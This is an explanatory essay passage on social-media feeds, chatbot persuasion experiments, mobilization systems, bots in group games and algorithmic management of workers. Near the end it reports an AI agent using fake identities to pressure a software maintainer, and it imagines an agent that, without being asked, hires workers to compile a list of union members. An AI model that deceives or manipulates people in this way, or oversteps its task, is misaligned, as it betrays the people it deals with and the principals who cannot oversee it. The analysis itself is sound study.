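Among the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked one moved towards conservative positions. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely than those who stayed to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. They were also more likely to think the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, at 25.2 per cent compared with 19.6 per cent of those who stayed. Those who switched were 7.4 points less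 likely to view the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively.

The changes in opinion, combined into one index, came to 0.12 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread). A reader would hardly notice a change this small. If the answers follow a bell curve, it would move someone from the middle of the group to ahead of about 55 per cent of it.

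Among the 3,759 people who had been using the ranked feed, switching it off did not measurably change any of these opinions. The switch did not affect party loyalty or dislike of the other party in either group.

### Why the studies disagree

Gauthier and colleagues explain the difference between switching the ranked feed on and switching it off by the accounts that people follow. The ranked feed showed users posts by conservative activists they did not follow, and some users started following them. Those activists' posts then appeared in the chronological feed as well. The researchers found that the chronological feeds of people they had switched to the ranked feed would have contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

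If this is right, the Meta experiments could not have found the effect critics worried about. By 2020, Facebook had been ranking people's feeds for years, and the ranking had already influenced whom they followed and which groups they joined. Turning it off for three months left those effects in place. The same problem would arise with a global brain that everybody had used since childhood, because there would be no unexposed people to compare them with.

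The explanation is uncertain because people who had chosen the chronological feed over the default may differ in personality from those who hadn't. The contrast remained after Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar traits, but they could not adjust for such things as a desire for control.

The amount of politics in the feed probably matters too. On Facebook in 2020, about seven in every 100 posts a typical user saw were political, and about four of those seven came from like-minded sources. Cutting posts from those sources by a third removes one or two political posts in every 100. On X in 2023, Gauthier and colleagues classified about half of the posts as political. The two studies used different classifiers, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is too large for the classifiers alone to explain.

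The treatments also differed in how directly they targeted the suspected cause. Putting Facebook's feed in chronological order gave people more political and untrustworthy content but less uncivil content, according to *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), a summary by IDDP, a research institute at George Washington University. These changes could push attitudes in opposite directions. Piccardi and colleagues changed only the posts they expected to make people hostile, and found that hostility changed.

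The University of St.Gallen's account of the X study suggests that opinions on current issues shift more quickly than deeper political identities. That fits the results of Gauthier and colleagues, but Piccardi and colleagues changed people's feelings about the other party in a week. Such feelings can therefore change when a feed is full of the right material, and X's own ranking apparently did not supply enough of it. It added posts by activists on both sides, but also a good deal of entertainment.

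Finally, the disagreement is partly about precision, and the results behind the "no effect" and "an effect" headlines may be quite similar. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each of their measures, but not smaller ones. The main effect on X was 0.12, with a margin of error from 0.04 to 0.21. An effect half as large as the one on X could have gone undetected on Facebook in 2020.

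These effects are all small. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* connects such results with a "minimal effects" tradition in communication research, whose findings suggest that media change people's minds less than critics fear. But a feed mostly rearranges what other people have written for other purposes, while a chatbot can write something new for the person using it and answer her objections.

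### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of persuasion by chatbots. The researchers had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 language models about a political proposal, such as a change in taxation or immigration policy. The model was instructed to persuade them, and they rated their agreement with the proposal from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared the ratings with those of people who had not had a persuasive conversation.

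In a typical condition, the models moved opinion by 9.4 points. A chat with GPT-4o moved people 41 per cent further than a 200-word message by the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52 per cent.

The researchers then varied one thing at a time to see what made a model more persuasive.

| What the researchers changed | Effect on persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in the model's basic training | +1.6 |
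| A later version of GPT-4o instead of an earlier one | +3.5 |
| Instructions to give facts and evidence, not just "be persuasive" | +2.3 |
| Software that picks the most persuasive of several draft replies, for open models | +2.3 |
| Information about the person | +0.4 |

As the last row shows, giving models a person's age, politics, party and own explanation of their views made the models barely more persuasive in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues. This is surprising, because much of the public worry about AI persuasion concerns messages tailored to each recipient, and the killer spam filter in *Rule 34* works by modelling people's individual weaknesses. The result doesn't show that targeting is harmless in general. The researchers did not look for people at a weak moment, as advertisers could do with teenagers who felt worthless. But in ordinary political argument, a good general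 case seems to persuade people nearly as well as a tailored one.

The row on draft replies describes the closest real counterpart to the simulated programs that learned to tamper with their users. Hackenburg and colleagues trained one model to predict how much each possible reply would change a person's mind. Another model wrote at least 12 drafts at every turn, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the persuasive effect of a small model, of a kind that can run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9. That matched a version of GPT-4o, so an owner would not need a giant hub to have this sort of influence. The large commercial models gained only about 0.6 points, perhaps because their drafts were rather similar.

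Most of the successful changes made the model produce more checkable claims. Across the instructions the researchers tried, each additional claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. Telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values worked less well than giving many facts.

Overall, 81 per cent of the models' claims were accurate, according to a language model that the researchers had checked against professional fact-checkers. But the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the later version of GPT-4o was told to give facts and evidence, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, of which 62 per cent were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than ten, of which 78 per cent were accurate. It therefore made at least nine inaccurate claims per conversation in the first case and about two in the second.

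The models' inaccuracy seems to be a by-product of producing so many claims, not the reason they persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. A company that trained an assistant to be as persuasive as possible would still get a less truthful one, even if nobody wanted it to lie.

### Against debaters and canvassers

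A shift of nine or ten points means little unless we know what a person could achieve in the same time. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with five groups of human persuaders. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a human or an AI. The researchers used a similar scale and ten British policy proposals, and gave the human persuaders a good deal of help. Debaters chose the proposals they expected to argue best, and the top performers in most groups could win up to £1,000.

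| Persuader | Experience and preparation | Average shift (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly chosen people | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | About 10,000 earlier conversations each, seven days' notice | 6.9 |
| 87 selected amateurs | Best performers in a tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | Semi-finalists or better at major competitions, eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
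| 43 of those debaters after coaching | Another eight hours or so with a tool built around the AI | 9.7 |
| AI models | Instructions to provide information | About 12.9 |

The coaching tool let debaters argue with the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. They then made 54 per cent more checkable claims per conversation, but the improvement in their results was too small to be statistically reliable. None of the 275 people tested had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

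Speed seems to explain most of the difference. A debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the models wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the models had to write short messages and wait as long as a debater would, their claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. On this evidence, the models argue no better than a very good debater but present much more material in 14 minutes.

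The result may not apply in other settings. The experiments took place in writing between strangers, and the software stopped people from pasting in prepared text, although a real campaigner would use it. A friend's message may persuade people in a way that no stranger's can. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that people may be more or less persuasive face to face.

The AI was also better than professional canvassers at persuading people to give up a small amount of money. In a further experiment, 2,888 people each received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Compared with people who had chatted about something neutral, those who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more, and those who had talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years. A pound just received from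 a researcher is easy to part with, so the result is weak evidence about large donations.

### From one point to ten million people

One per cent of a billion people is ten million people. Kramer and colleagues used a version of this calculation in 2014. It makes even small effects look alarming, and it is easy to misuse.

Studies that report only average shifts in opinion don't show how many people would vote differently. If opinions on a proposal are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and everyone moves up by one point, one person in a hundred crosses the middle, which is ten million people in a billion. But if half of them start at 10 and the other half at 90, everyone can move up by one point, or even ten, without any opponent becoming a supporter.

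In a direct measurement of the effect of conversation, 48 per cent of people who initially opposed a proposal supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to various groups of human persuaders. These shifts are large, but people gave their answers immediately after the conversation, on subjects that many of them had probably not thought about much.

There is also one good measurement of a small effect on a very large number of people. *Social influence and political mobilization* describes an experiment during the 2010 US congressional election, in which researchers randomized messages encouraging people to vote among 61 million Facebook users. They matched 6 million of them to public voting records and estimated that the message led about 60,000 more people to vote directly, and another 280,000 through their close friends. Together, that is

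$$\frac{340{,}000}{61{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.56\%$$

of those in the experiment. The direct effect was about one person in a thousand. So a company really can change what hundreds of thousands of people do with a single message, and if they all lived in the right places and voted the same way, they could decide a close election. The other 99 per cent or more did what they would have done anyway. Tilting a close contest is a serious power, but it is a long way from controlling a population, which would mean getting most people to accept things that they would otherwise reject.

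### Effects that fade

Persuasion wears off over time. In the 2025 study, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 study, 2,782 people answered a follow-up five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new decision to give.

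The decline seems to slow over time. If 40 per cent of an effect survived each month, 12.9 points would shrink to about a thousandth of a point after ten months, but the researchers found 1.9 points. The two studies used different models and proposals, so we can't draw a precise curve through both. Most of the loss probably happens early, and a little of the change probably lasts.

Fading would protect people well against a campaign that reaches them once. It is a weaker protection against an adviser whom they consult all day, which is what Heylighen expects a global brain to be. Suppose that a person has one persuasive conversation a month on the same subject, that each adds 13 points, and that 40 per cent of the accumulated effect survives until the next. Right after each conversation, the total is 13 points, then 18.2, then 20.3, and it approaches

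$$\frac{13}{1 - 0.4} \approx 21.7$$

No experiment described here tested this assumption. The effects of repeated conversations might add up, a second conversation might only restore the effect of the first, or people might get tired of the subject. Hackenburg and colleagues name this as a question for future research. For a network that people never leave, it is probably the most important unknown on this list.

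None of this can happen unless people listen, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn in both studies that few people may choose to have long political discussions with a machine without being paid. The volunteers received about £12 an hour, so a 14-minute conversation cost the researchers around £2.80. At that rate, one conversation with each of a billion people would cost £2.8 billion, and ten months later their views would have moved by two points.

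The warning applies more to a campaign than to a widely used assistant. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, so a hub does not have to buy their attention. But it would have to insert its arguments into conversations about other things, and one sentence in a reply about a recipe, for example, is unlikely to shift anyone's views by 13 points.

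### Rivals and suppliers

In a real dispute, more than one side has a chatbot. If two campaigns are equally persuasive and reach equal numbers of people, their effects on average opinion should cancel. If one of them gets 60 per cent of the conversations and the other 40, the average moves by

$$(0.6 - 0.4) \times 13 = 2.6$$

points. The advantage then depends on reach and not on the quality of the argument.

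If each person talks to only one of the two chatbots, everyone's opinion shifts 13 points, some in one direction and some in the other. Average opinion hardly changes, but people are further apart and have been influenced just as much. To resist the influence, each person would have to hear both sides.

The chatbot experiments do not test this, because each conversation had only one persuader. The experiments on X come closer. Their volunteers kept watching television, talking to friends and reading other websites, so the researchers found effects even with those other influences present. But no opponent knew about the experiments or tried to counteract them, as a rival campaign would.

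Cancellation also fails if both campaigns depend on the same supplier. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the company behind a persuasive model can decide which positions it will argue for and which it won't. The company might give one side a model that argues very persuasively and the other a model that argues hesitantly, and each side would see only its own. So in a network with a few large hubs, competition between a hub's users does little to protect people from its owner. Competition between hubs protects them better, as long as people consult more than one.

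### Whether it was manipulation

Even a large change of opinion need not result from manipulation. If a chatbot changes someone's mind by giving her true and relevant facts that she didn't know, that respects her judgement. Most of what the models did in these experiments looks at first like this, because they persuaded people with information rather than flattery or threats.

In the 2026 study, false claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones. People who had heard many false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up, and they felt as well informed by a false claim as by a true one. If people can't tell good reasons from bad ones, a persuader can easily bypass their judgement, even without trying to. In ordinary life, people can look something up before they decide, but that is harder when they hear 37 claims in a quarter of an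 hour.

Hackenburg and colleagues offer three explanations of why making more claims persuades people more, and they say their data can't distinguish between them. Each claim might add a little weight. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular listener. Or people might take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. In the first two cases, people could still be weighing reasons. The third is a shortcut, and a system that learned to rely on it would be manipulating people under the working definition, even if every claim were true.

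The follow-up gives some evidence against the third explanation. Opinions that people form without much thought tend to fade faster, so if the AI's effect rested on a shortcut, it should have faded sooner than the effect of slower human arguments. But the AI kept about 14 per cent of its effect and the human persuaders about 5 per cent, although the human figure is too uncertain for the difference to mean much. A more direct test would add true but weak points to a short, strong case. If the longer version persuaded more people, they would be responding to the number of points.

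## How a network gets people to act

The chatbot experiments mostly measured opinions, but someone can change her mind about a tax without acting on it. A network that plans roads or delivers medicines depends on people doing particular things at particular times, and it can sometimes get them to do so without changing their opinions. People may do a job because it pays, because they enjoy it or because everyone around them is doing it, and never form a view on what the job is for.

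### Systems designed to motivate

Heylighen and his colleagues have proposed a technology for getting people to act, which they call a mobilization system. *ZWERM*, a 2013 paper about an app for urban neighbourhoods, quotes their definition of it as a system of people and technology that motivates people to work towards "a given objective" and coordinates their efforts.

Downes (2016), in *Organizing*, quotes an earlier text in which Heylighen explains how such a system would work. It would first help people agree on their most important goals, partly through online discussion. It would then motivate them to work towards those goals, and combine their contributions so that the group achieved as much as possible. For motivation, Heylighen relies on the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's idea of "flow", a state of complete concentration on a task, which requires clear goals, immediate feedback,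 and tasks that are neither too hard nor too easy. Heylighen expected people to get more done and be more satisfied.

Suppose the residents of a street agree to restore a neglected park. An app assigns each of them a flower bed to clear, shows on a map which beds are finished, and offers heavier work to those who want it. The app doesn't bypass anyone's judgement, because the residents chose the goal and the map gives them accurate, useful information.

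Clear goals, quick feedback and well-chosen tasks would work just as well if the residents had not chosen the goal. Anybody can supply "a given objective", including a landlord who wants tenants to report on one another. People in a state of flow also think about the next step rather than whether the project is worthwhile, which is harmless when they are gardening but less so when they are informing on their neighbours. The agreement at the start therefore protects people in Heylighen's plan, but the rest of the system can run without it.

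Heylighen also recommends using techniques from psychology and behavioural economics to present goals as persuasively as possible. *ZWERM* adds that a mobilization system should follow the principle of libertarian paternalism, encouraging people to do what is good for the community without legally requiring it. This principle rules out coercion but not manipulation, which Heylighen's assurance about the intelligent web also failed to rule out.

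The neighbourhood app relied on gamification, the use of game elements such as points and levels outside games. The game researcher Deterding compared gamification to adding MSG to food to make it taste better. He also connected it with a thriller, evidently Suarez's *Daemon*, in which a program uses game levels to direct people.

Game elements can inform people or pressure them. A resident who reads in the app that six of the eight flower beds are clear learns something about the park. A warning that she will lose her 30-day streak unless she logs in tonight pressures her with a loss that the app's designers invented. Like the shop's countdown clock, it can work even on someone who knows this. Such a warning is close to manipulation, even if the park benefits. One way to tell the two kinds of message apart is to check whether any reason to do the work remains without the points.

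In paid work, there is also the question of who gets the benefit. Kim and Werbach (2016), in *More than just a game*, warn designers to consider whether gamification takes unfair advantage of workers. Imagine a warehouse where 20 people each pack 400 parcels a day and the firm makes 20 pence on each parcel. A daily contest with a £10 prize makes everyone work 10 per cent faster, which brings the firm an extra

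$$20 \times 40 \times £0.20 = £160$$

a day. The packers share £10, or 50 pence each on average, for a tenth more work. They might not mind if the contest makes a dull day pass more quickly and they can ignore it when they are tired. If the slowest packers start losing shifts, it is no longer a game.

Heylighen has also written critically about how societies motivate their members. In *Social Systems Programming I* (2017), he, Lenartowicz and colleagues argue that social systems program people strongly enough to override the instincts for survival and procreation. Society rewards the actions it approves of and passes on stories that promise future rewards. Its rituals suppress dissenting beliefs through cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs clash with one another or with what they do. The paper concludes that these mechanisms commonly hold back individual freedom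 and social progress.

An app could use all of these mechanisms, with points for approved actions, the promise of a higher rank, and a daily pledge that other users can see. The pledge might change people's opinions by getting them to act first, which the persuasion experiments did not test. Someone who has reported on her neighbours every day for a year may find it easier to decide that reporting is good than to admit that she has behaved badly.

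### People as parts of a program

In 2012 Abraham Bernstein, Mark Klein and Thomas Malone asked how to "program" the global brain. Projects such as Wikipedia had succeeded, but most attempts to combine people and computers had failed or needed a long series of corrections, for reasons nobody understood well. The researchers wanted general methods to replace this trial and error.

"Programming the Global Brain" points out that people differ from computers in ways that matter to a programmer. People vary in their abilities and in the mistakes they make. They also act in their own interest, so a program that includes them has to offer incentives, such as money, fame, fun or the chance to help others.

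The instructions in such a program can range from exact to vague. At the exact end, the programmer divides a job into tiny tasks and specifies their order, as in a supply chain. She can be less exact by setting the rules and rewards of a game and letting the players find their own solution. At the vague end, she states only part of a goal. Bernstein and his colleagues called for programming languages that cover this range, and for a "social operating system" that would allocate people to tasks, much as a computer's operating system allocates memory and processing time.

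Programs of this kind can deal with human error by giving several people the same task. If each person mislabels a photograph 20 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority of three people is wrong with probability

$$3 \times 0.2^2 \times 0.8 + 0.2^3 = 0.104$$

With five people the figure falls to about 6 per cent. Using more people makes the result more reliable and each person easier to replace. If one of the five objects to the task and stops, the software can send the photograph to somebody else, so her objection doesn't change the outcome.

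Bernstein and his colleagues wrote that programmers would have to give up the idea of command and control and learn to cultivate societies of independent people. But one technique they described uses someone's motivation for one task to get another task done. Their example was reCAPTCHA, a test that websites used to keep out automated programs. Users typed in words from scanned documents to prove that they were human, and in doing so transcribed the documents.

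Users of reCAPTCHA had a good reason to type the words, since they wanted to get into the website. Many probably didn't know about the second purpose, digitising books, but few would have refused to help. The technique would be more troubling if they would have rejected the second purpose.

### A bot that breaks a deadlock

In 2017, Hirokazu Shirado and Nicholas Christakis tested whether a few simple bots (programs that take part alongside people) could help a group coordinate. In their colouring problem, each member of a network picked a colour, and the group succeeded when no two linked members had the same one. *Human-machine social systems*, a 2024 review by Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues, reports that groups reached a solution faster when the bots sometimes acted at random and held central positions, in networks where a few members had many links and most had few. The bots helped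 most when solutions were hard to find.

A small example shows why random behaviour can help. Four players, A, B, C and D, are linked in a row, and each must be red or blue without matching a neighbour. A and D are red, while B and C are both blue, so B and C clash. If B changes to red, she clashes with A instead, and if C changes to red, he clashes with D. A and D have no clash, so they have no reason to move. The problem is unsolved, but no player can improve his or her own position. Suppose that D is a bot that changes colour at random. If D turns blue, C can turn red, and no neighbours clash.

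| Stage | A | B | C | D | Clashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The group is stuck | red | blue | blue | red | B and C |
| D changes at random | red | blue | blue | blue | B and C, C and D |
| C responds | red | blue | red | blue | none |

The bot briefly makes things worse, because C now clashes with both of his neighbours. This gives C a good reason to change, and his change solves the whole problem. A bot that changed colour constantly would help less, because C would have no time to respond before it changed again. A bot in a central position has more neighbours, so each of its random moves gives more people a reason to reconsider.

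In the experiment, the bots also reduced conflicts between people who had no direct link to a bot. They helped even when participants knew they were dealing with machines. Bots that copy human behaviour seem to be less useful. In a different game, where players had to form groups, Tsvetkova and colleagues report that bots trained on human behaviour adapted slowly, and that mixed groups did worse than groups of only people or only bots.

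The colouring experiment shows that a mixed network can steer its members to their own benefit, at least when they all want the same result. This doesn't look like manipulation, because the bot changes the situation people face and they respond to it sensibly. They don't have to believe anything false, which is presumably why telling them about the machines did no harm.

The same method can favour one member over another, though. If the bot is at A's end of the row and A changes to blue, B clashes with both neighbours. She changes to red, and the final order is blue, red, blue, red, which also solves the problem. But if red is worth £10 to whoever has it, B gets the money in this version and C gets it in the other. Whoever places the bot can therefore decide who benefits, even though every player makes reasonable moves and the group succeeds either way.

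### When the bots have to stay hidden

Secrecy matters more when people have to trust one another. Suppose ten people can each put £1 into a pot, which the organiser doubles and divides equally among them. As with the coal stoves, each person is better off keeping her £1, but if everyone does, they all end up with less than if everyone had contributed.

According to Tsvetkova and colleagues, people often wait for someone else to cooperate first. A few bots that always cooperate can therefore get a group cooperating, especially if they are spread through the network so that they deal with many different people. But people are less cooperative with bots than with other people. In one experiment, groups did no better with bots than without them when participants could tell which members were bots. In another, participants knew there were bots but not which members they were. The bots' direct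 neighbours cooperated slightly more, but cooperation across the whole network did not improve significantly.

A network designer who wants more cooperation thus has a reason to keep her bots secret. People contribute because they believe other people have been generous, and they would probably contribute less if they knew that some of the generosity came from bots. Hiding the bots is manipulation under the working definition, even if everyone ends up richer. The tactic also has a limit, because once people see many others cooperating, they are more likely to exploit them.

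A network can sometimes influence people without hiding what it is doing. Tsvetkova and colleagues describe research in which several hidden bots failed to increase cooperation, but a single bot that acted openly succeeded by suggesting that cooperative players link to one another and cut their links to players who exploited them. People could see what the bot was doing and judge its suggestions for themselves. Nobody had tricked the players who lost their links, though they may have felt coerced.

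Bots can also lead people by example in markets. Tsvetkova and colleagues cite a study of an online cryptocurrency marketplace in which human traders tended to buy after a bot had bought, which increased the volume of trading. If the bot's owner already held the currency, she could profit from the higher demand, and the traders might think they had spotted a trend themselves.

### Work that software assigns

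In *Towards an Intelligent Network for Matching Offer and Demand*, Heylighen explains how a global brain could organise most of the world's work. He uses the word "challenge" for any situation that prompts someone to act because it contains a problem or an opportunity. Each person deals with as much of a challenge as her skills allow, and the rest becomes a challenge for someone else. The network would send each demand to the people most ready to meet it. Heylighen mentions Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks online, and the freelancing site oDesk as existing systems that match workers with work.

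He imagines a future system without money, and one of his objections to markets is that they ignore the wishes of people who cannot pay. But existing platforms use money, and on a platform that tries to keep its costs down, the person most ready to do a job may be the one who most urgently needs the pay.

Researchers call it algorithmic management when software does a supervisor's work, such as assigning jobs, setting pay and sending reminders. For example, a delivery platform might have two couriers. Ann has rent to pay and accepts £4 for a delivery, while Ben refuses anything below £6. In Heylighen's design, a rule grows stronger each time it succeeds. If the platform counts an accepted offer as a success, the rule "offer Ann £4" grows stronger whenever she accepts. The software never tests how she would respond to £5, and she never learns that Ben gets £6 for the same distance. Over 1,000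 deliveries, the platform saves £2,000 by using Ann instead of Ben.

A low offer is not manipulation in itself, because Ann can compare the money with the effort. The platform starts to interfere with her judgement if it gives her only a few seconds to answer, or hides how far she will have to ride until she has accepted. She can still refuse, but she can't weigh the offer properly. The platform may have an innocent reason for a short deadline, since the customer's food is getting cold. One way to test whether the deadline affects couriers' decisions is to allow more time for jobs that aren't urgent and see whether they refuse more of the badly paid ones.

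Prompts can have a similar effect. Ann has earned £92 and is about to stop for the day when she gets a message that she is only £8 away from £100. The message is true, but £100 has no special importance. The message also omits that she will probably have to ride for another hour and spend £3 on fuel to earn the £8, which leaves her with £5. If she was stopping because she was tired and the message persuades her to continue, she has given a round number more weight than her tiredness.

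The platform may also send the prompt to many couriers at once. Suppose that 30 couriers share 60 orders an hour at £5 each, so each earns £10. The platform then persuades ten more couriers to keep working. The 40 couriers now get 1.5 orders each and earn £7.50. The platform still pays £300 in total and its customers wait less, so it gains from the prompt, while the original 30 couriers lose a quarter of their income. Ann could weigh her tiredness against another hour's work, but she couldn't know how many other people had received the same message.

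Some platforms may prefer to phrase this as advice. Tsvetkova and colleagues report that people tend to trust advice from an algorithm more than advice from another person, but may avoid it if they think it threatens their control over the decision. A suggestion that Ann is free to ignore could therefore influence her more than an order would. Whether she is really free to ignore it depends on what the software does to couriers who often refuse.

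### When an AI agent does the hiring

On most platforms, a person or company wants work done and the software finds someone to do it. By 2026, some services also let AI agents, which are systems that take actions over many steps, hire people. An agent can't do physical tasks itself, so it might pay someone to collect a parcel or photograph a building.

Such a service shows that somebody is offering the arrangement, but not that agents direct human workers on a large scale. To establish that, we would need to know how many jobs had been completed and paid for, and whether an agent had initiated them or merely passed on its owner's instructions. If a man tells his agent to have his shoes repaired and the agent books a courier, the man is the employer and the agent is closer to a secretary. The case is different if the agent has a broad goal, decides that it needs a person's help and chooses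 what to tell that person.

An honest offer from an agent is no more manipulative than the same offer from a company. But the worker may want to know that her employer is a machine, for instance because she would then ask different questions about the purpose of the job.

There is better evidence that agents sometimes pressure people. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, reported that an agent had used fake identities to pressure a software maintainer, who decides which changes to accept into a program, but the maintainer refused.

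Fake identities work by making one source look like several. Suppose that a maintainer thinks each independent request for a change doubles the odds that the change is needed. Four requests from four people would multiply the odds by

$$2^4 = 16$$

but four requests from one agent under four names should only double them. A maintainer who didn't notice would be reasoning well from false evidence. This is manipulation on almost any definition, because the influence is hidden and depends on trickery.

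The incident demonstrates that an agent can attempt this, and that a person can resist it. A single refusal says little about how often such attempts would succeed, since maintainers are used to judging requests from strangers and other people may be less careful. An agent can also approach far more people than a human con artist could. If only one person in 100 would give in, and people decide independently, the chance that at least one of 300 people gives in is

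$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95$$

This matters most when any one of many people could do what the agent needs. When it needs one particular person, such as the only maintainer of a program, that person's refusal is a real obstacle. People can also warn one another, which would make later attempts less likely to succeed than this calculation assumes.

### A job divided into small tasks

An agent or a company doesn't need to pressure people who don't recognise what their work is for. Suppose an employer wants a list of staff who attended a trade union meeting. One worker on a platform copies names from a photograph of name badges. Another looks up the job titles for a list of names. Others check spellings, remove duplicates and sort the result by department. Many people would refuse to help an employer identify union members, but few would object to checking spellings.

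Large platforms hide the purpose of a job better than small offices do. Suppose that a job has five parts, and that a worker who gets two of them will guess what it is for. If software hands out the parts at random among ten people, the chance that nobody gets two is

$$0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.7 \times 0.6 \approx 0.30$$

so there is a 70 per cent chance that somebody guesses. Among 1,000 people, that chance falls to about 1 per cent. The ten people in an office may also talk to one another over lunch, while workers on a platform may never meet.

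Heylighen's system for passing on challenges would have the same effect without anyone intending to conceal anything. Each person receives whatever the previous one left unfinished and does not need to know where the work began. This makes cooperation easier, because nobody has to understand the whole problem to help solve it. It also means that people could help with a project they would oppose if they knew what it was.

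Dividing up work and keeping its purpose secret are not always wrong. In some medical trials, the staff who measure patients' blood pressure do not know which patients received the drug, so their expectations cannot affect the measurements. They understand why this is kept from them and have agreed to it. The worker who copied the names from the badges did not know, when she agreed to the task, that anybody was hiding something from her. Her judgement was sound, but the person who divided the job made sure she could not see enough to judge what it was for.

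The maintainer could refuse because somebody had asked him for something he could recognise as wrong. In other cases, nobody may receive such a request. A manager might ask an AI agent to find out why staff morale has fallen. The agent might decide to compare people who attend union meetings with people who don't, and hire workers to compile a list of who attends. The manager never asked for the list, and none of the workers knew they were making one.

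## Whether the network would gain by leaving people free

The workers who compiled the list of union members were useful because each did a small task without asking what it was for. Heylighen's main reply to people who fear a global brain is that members like these would make it stupid. He writes in the FAQ on Principia Cybernetica Web that if everybody made the same choices, the network would be no smarter than one person, because its intelligence comes from people with different experiences and points of view. If he is right, a global brain that manipulated its participants into thinking alike would make itself less intelligent.

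His argument rests on the law of requisite variety, which the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby formulated in the 1950s. Under this law, a regulator needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it faces. Ashby used "regulator" for anything meant to keep results steady in a changing world, such as a thermostat, a doctor or a government.

Suppose a repair crew faces 100 kinds of fault and knows 10 kinds of repair, and that the same repair applied to two different faults always gives two different results. However the crew matches repairs to faults, it has to use at least one repair for 10 or more faults, since 10 repairs used for nine faults each would cover only 90. Those faults end in different results, so the number of outcomes is at least

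$$\frac{100}{10} = 10$$

If only one outcome counts as "fixed", each repair can fix only one fault, so the crew can fix at most 10 of the 100. To fix them all, it would need 100 kinds of repair. This depends on the assumption that the same repair gives different results for different faults. Restarting a computer fixes many unrelated faults, and where such general remedies exist, a regulator needs less variety.

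In *The superorganism*, a 2000 page on Principia Cybernetica Web, Heylighen applies the law to humanity as a whole. He argues that to survive and control its environment, a global organism should maximise both its members' capacity to decide for themselves and the diversity of their strategies. A collective like the Borg would therefore be very inefficient. In *The Global Superorganism* (2007), he also cites the cyberneticist Arvid Aulin's law that a system needs fewer layers of control when its members are better able to regulate things themselves.

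His best illustration is an ant colony. Ants follow trails that other ants have laid, but some regularly wander off. If none did, the colony would starve once it had used up the food at the end of its existing trails.

Suppose that a colony sends out 100 ants a day, that each ant on the trail brings home one crumb, and that 1,000 crumbs lie at the end of it. If every ant follows the trail, the food lasts ten days. If ten ants wander instead, and each has a 5 per cent chance a day of finding a new source, the colony collects only 90 crumbs a day. But the chance that at least one ant finds new food within ten days is

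$$1 - 0.95^{100} \approx 0.994$$

The colony has given up a tenth of its daily income for near certainty that it will eat next week. Sending out 50 wanderers would halve its income and hardly improve the odds. So the colony gains a great deal from the first few wanderers and very little from the rest. Heylighen writes that a global organism should maximise diversity, but his example only supports having enough of it. A network could get enough from a small minority of explorers while everybody else followed the trail.

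### Dictators and left shoes

Heylighen also answers the objection that a superorganism sounds like a totalitarian state. He says regimes such as Stalin's arose because one person or a small group wanted to keep power and privileges at everybody else's expense. The Soviet economy also lacked feedback. Its planners issued commands with little regard for their effects, and could not work out, for example, how many left shoes the population needed. He expects a global brain to adjust constantly to what happens, as an organism does.

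A manipulative network would have the feedback that Soviet planners lacked, so this explanation of their failure, though good, offers little reassurance. Better feedback makes steering more effective, whatever its aim. A planner who knew everybody's shoe size could meet the demand for shoes, and if she also knew which message makes each person buy another pair, she could increase that demand.

He also argues that global integration limits the powerful more than ordinary people. As organisations come to depend on one another, each finds it harder to dominate the rest, and would-be dictators and robber barons lose the most. This is plausible where the dependence is roughly equal, but in a network with large hubs, much of it will probably be unequal. Suppose 1,000 shops each make 60 per cent of their sales through one online marketplace, which earns its income equally from them. A shop that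 quarrels with the marketplace risks 60 per cent of its sales, while the marketplace risks 0.1 per cent of its income.

As evidence, Heylighen cites the growth in freedom, individualism and democracy that he saw when he wrote. He expected it to continue because specialisation gives people more occupations to choose from and better technology lets them move and speak more freely. Such trends can reverse, and they don't measure manipulation. A woman may have more jobs to choose from than her grandmother had and still face far more skilful attempts to influence her choice.

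*The Global Superorganism* concedes that central control has an advantage, because people can examine it and improve it. Voters can replace a government that works badly but not the global market. They couldn't vote out harmful steering that arose from a whole network either, which makes it in some ways a harder problem than a dictator.

### Different methods, the same wants

Ashby's law concerns the number of responses a regulator has. It assumes that somebody has already decided which outcome counts as good. The repair crew may need 100 methods, but the owner of the machines decides what "fixed" means, and the crew doesn't need a variety of views about that.

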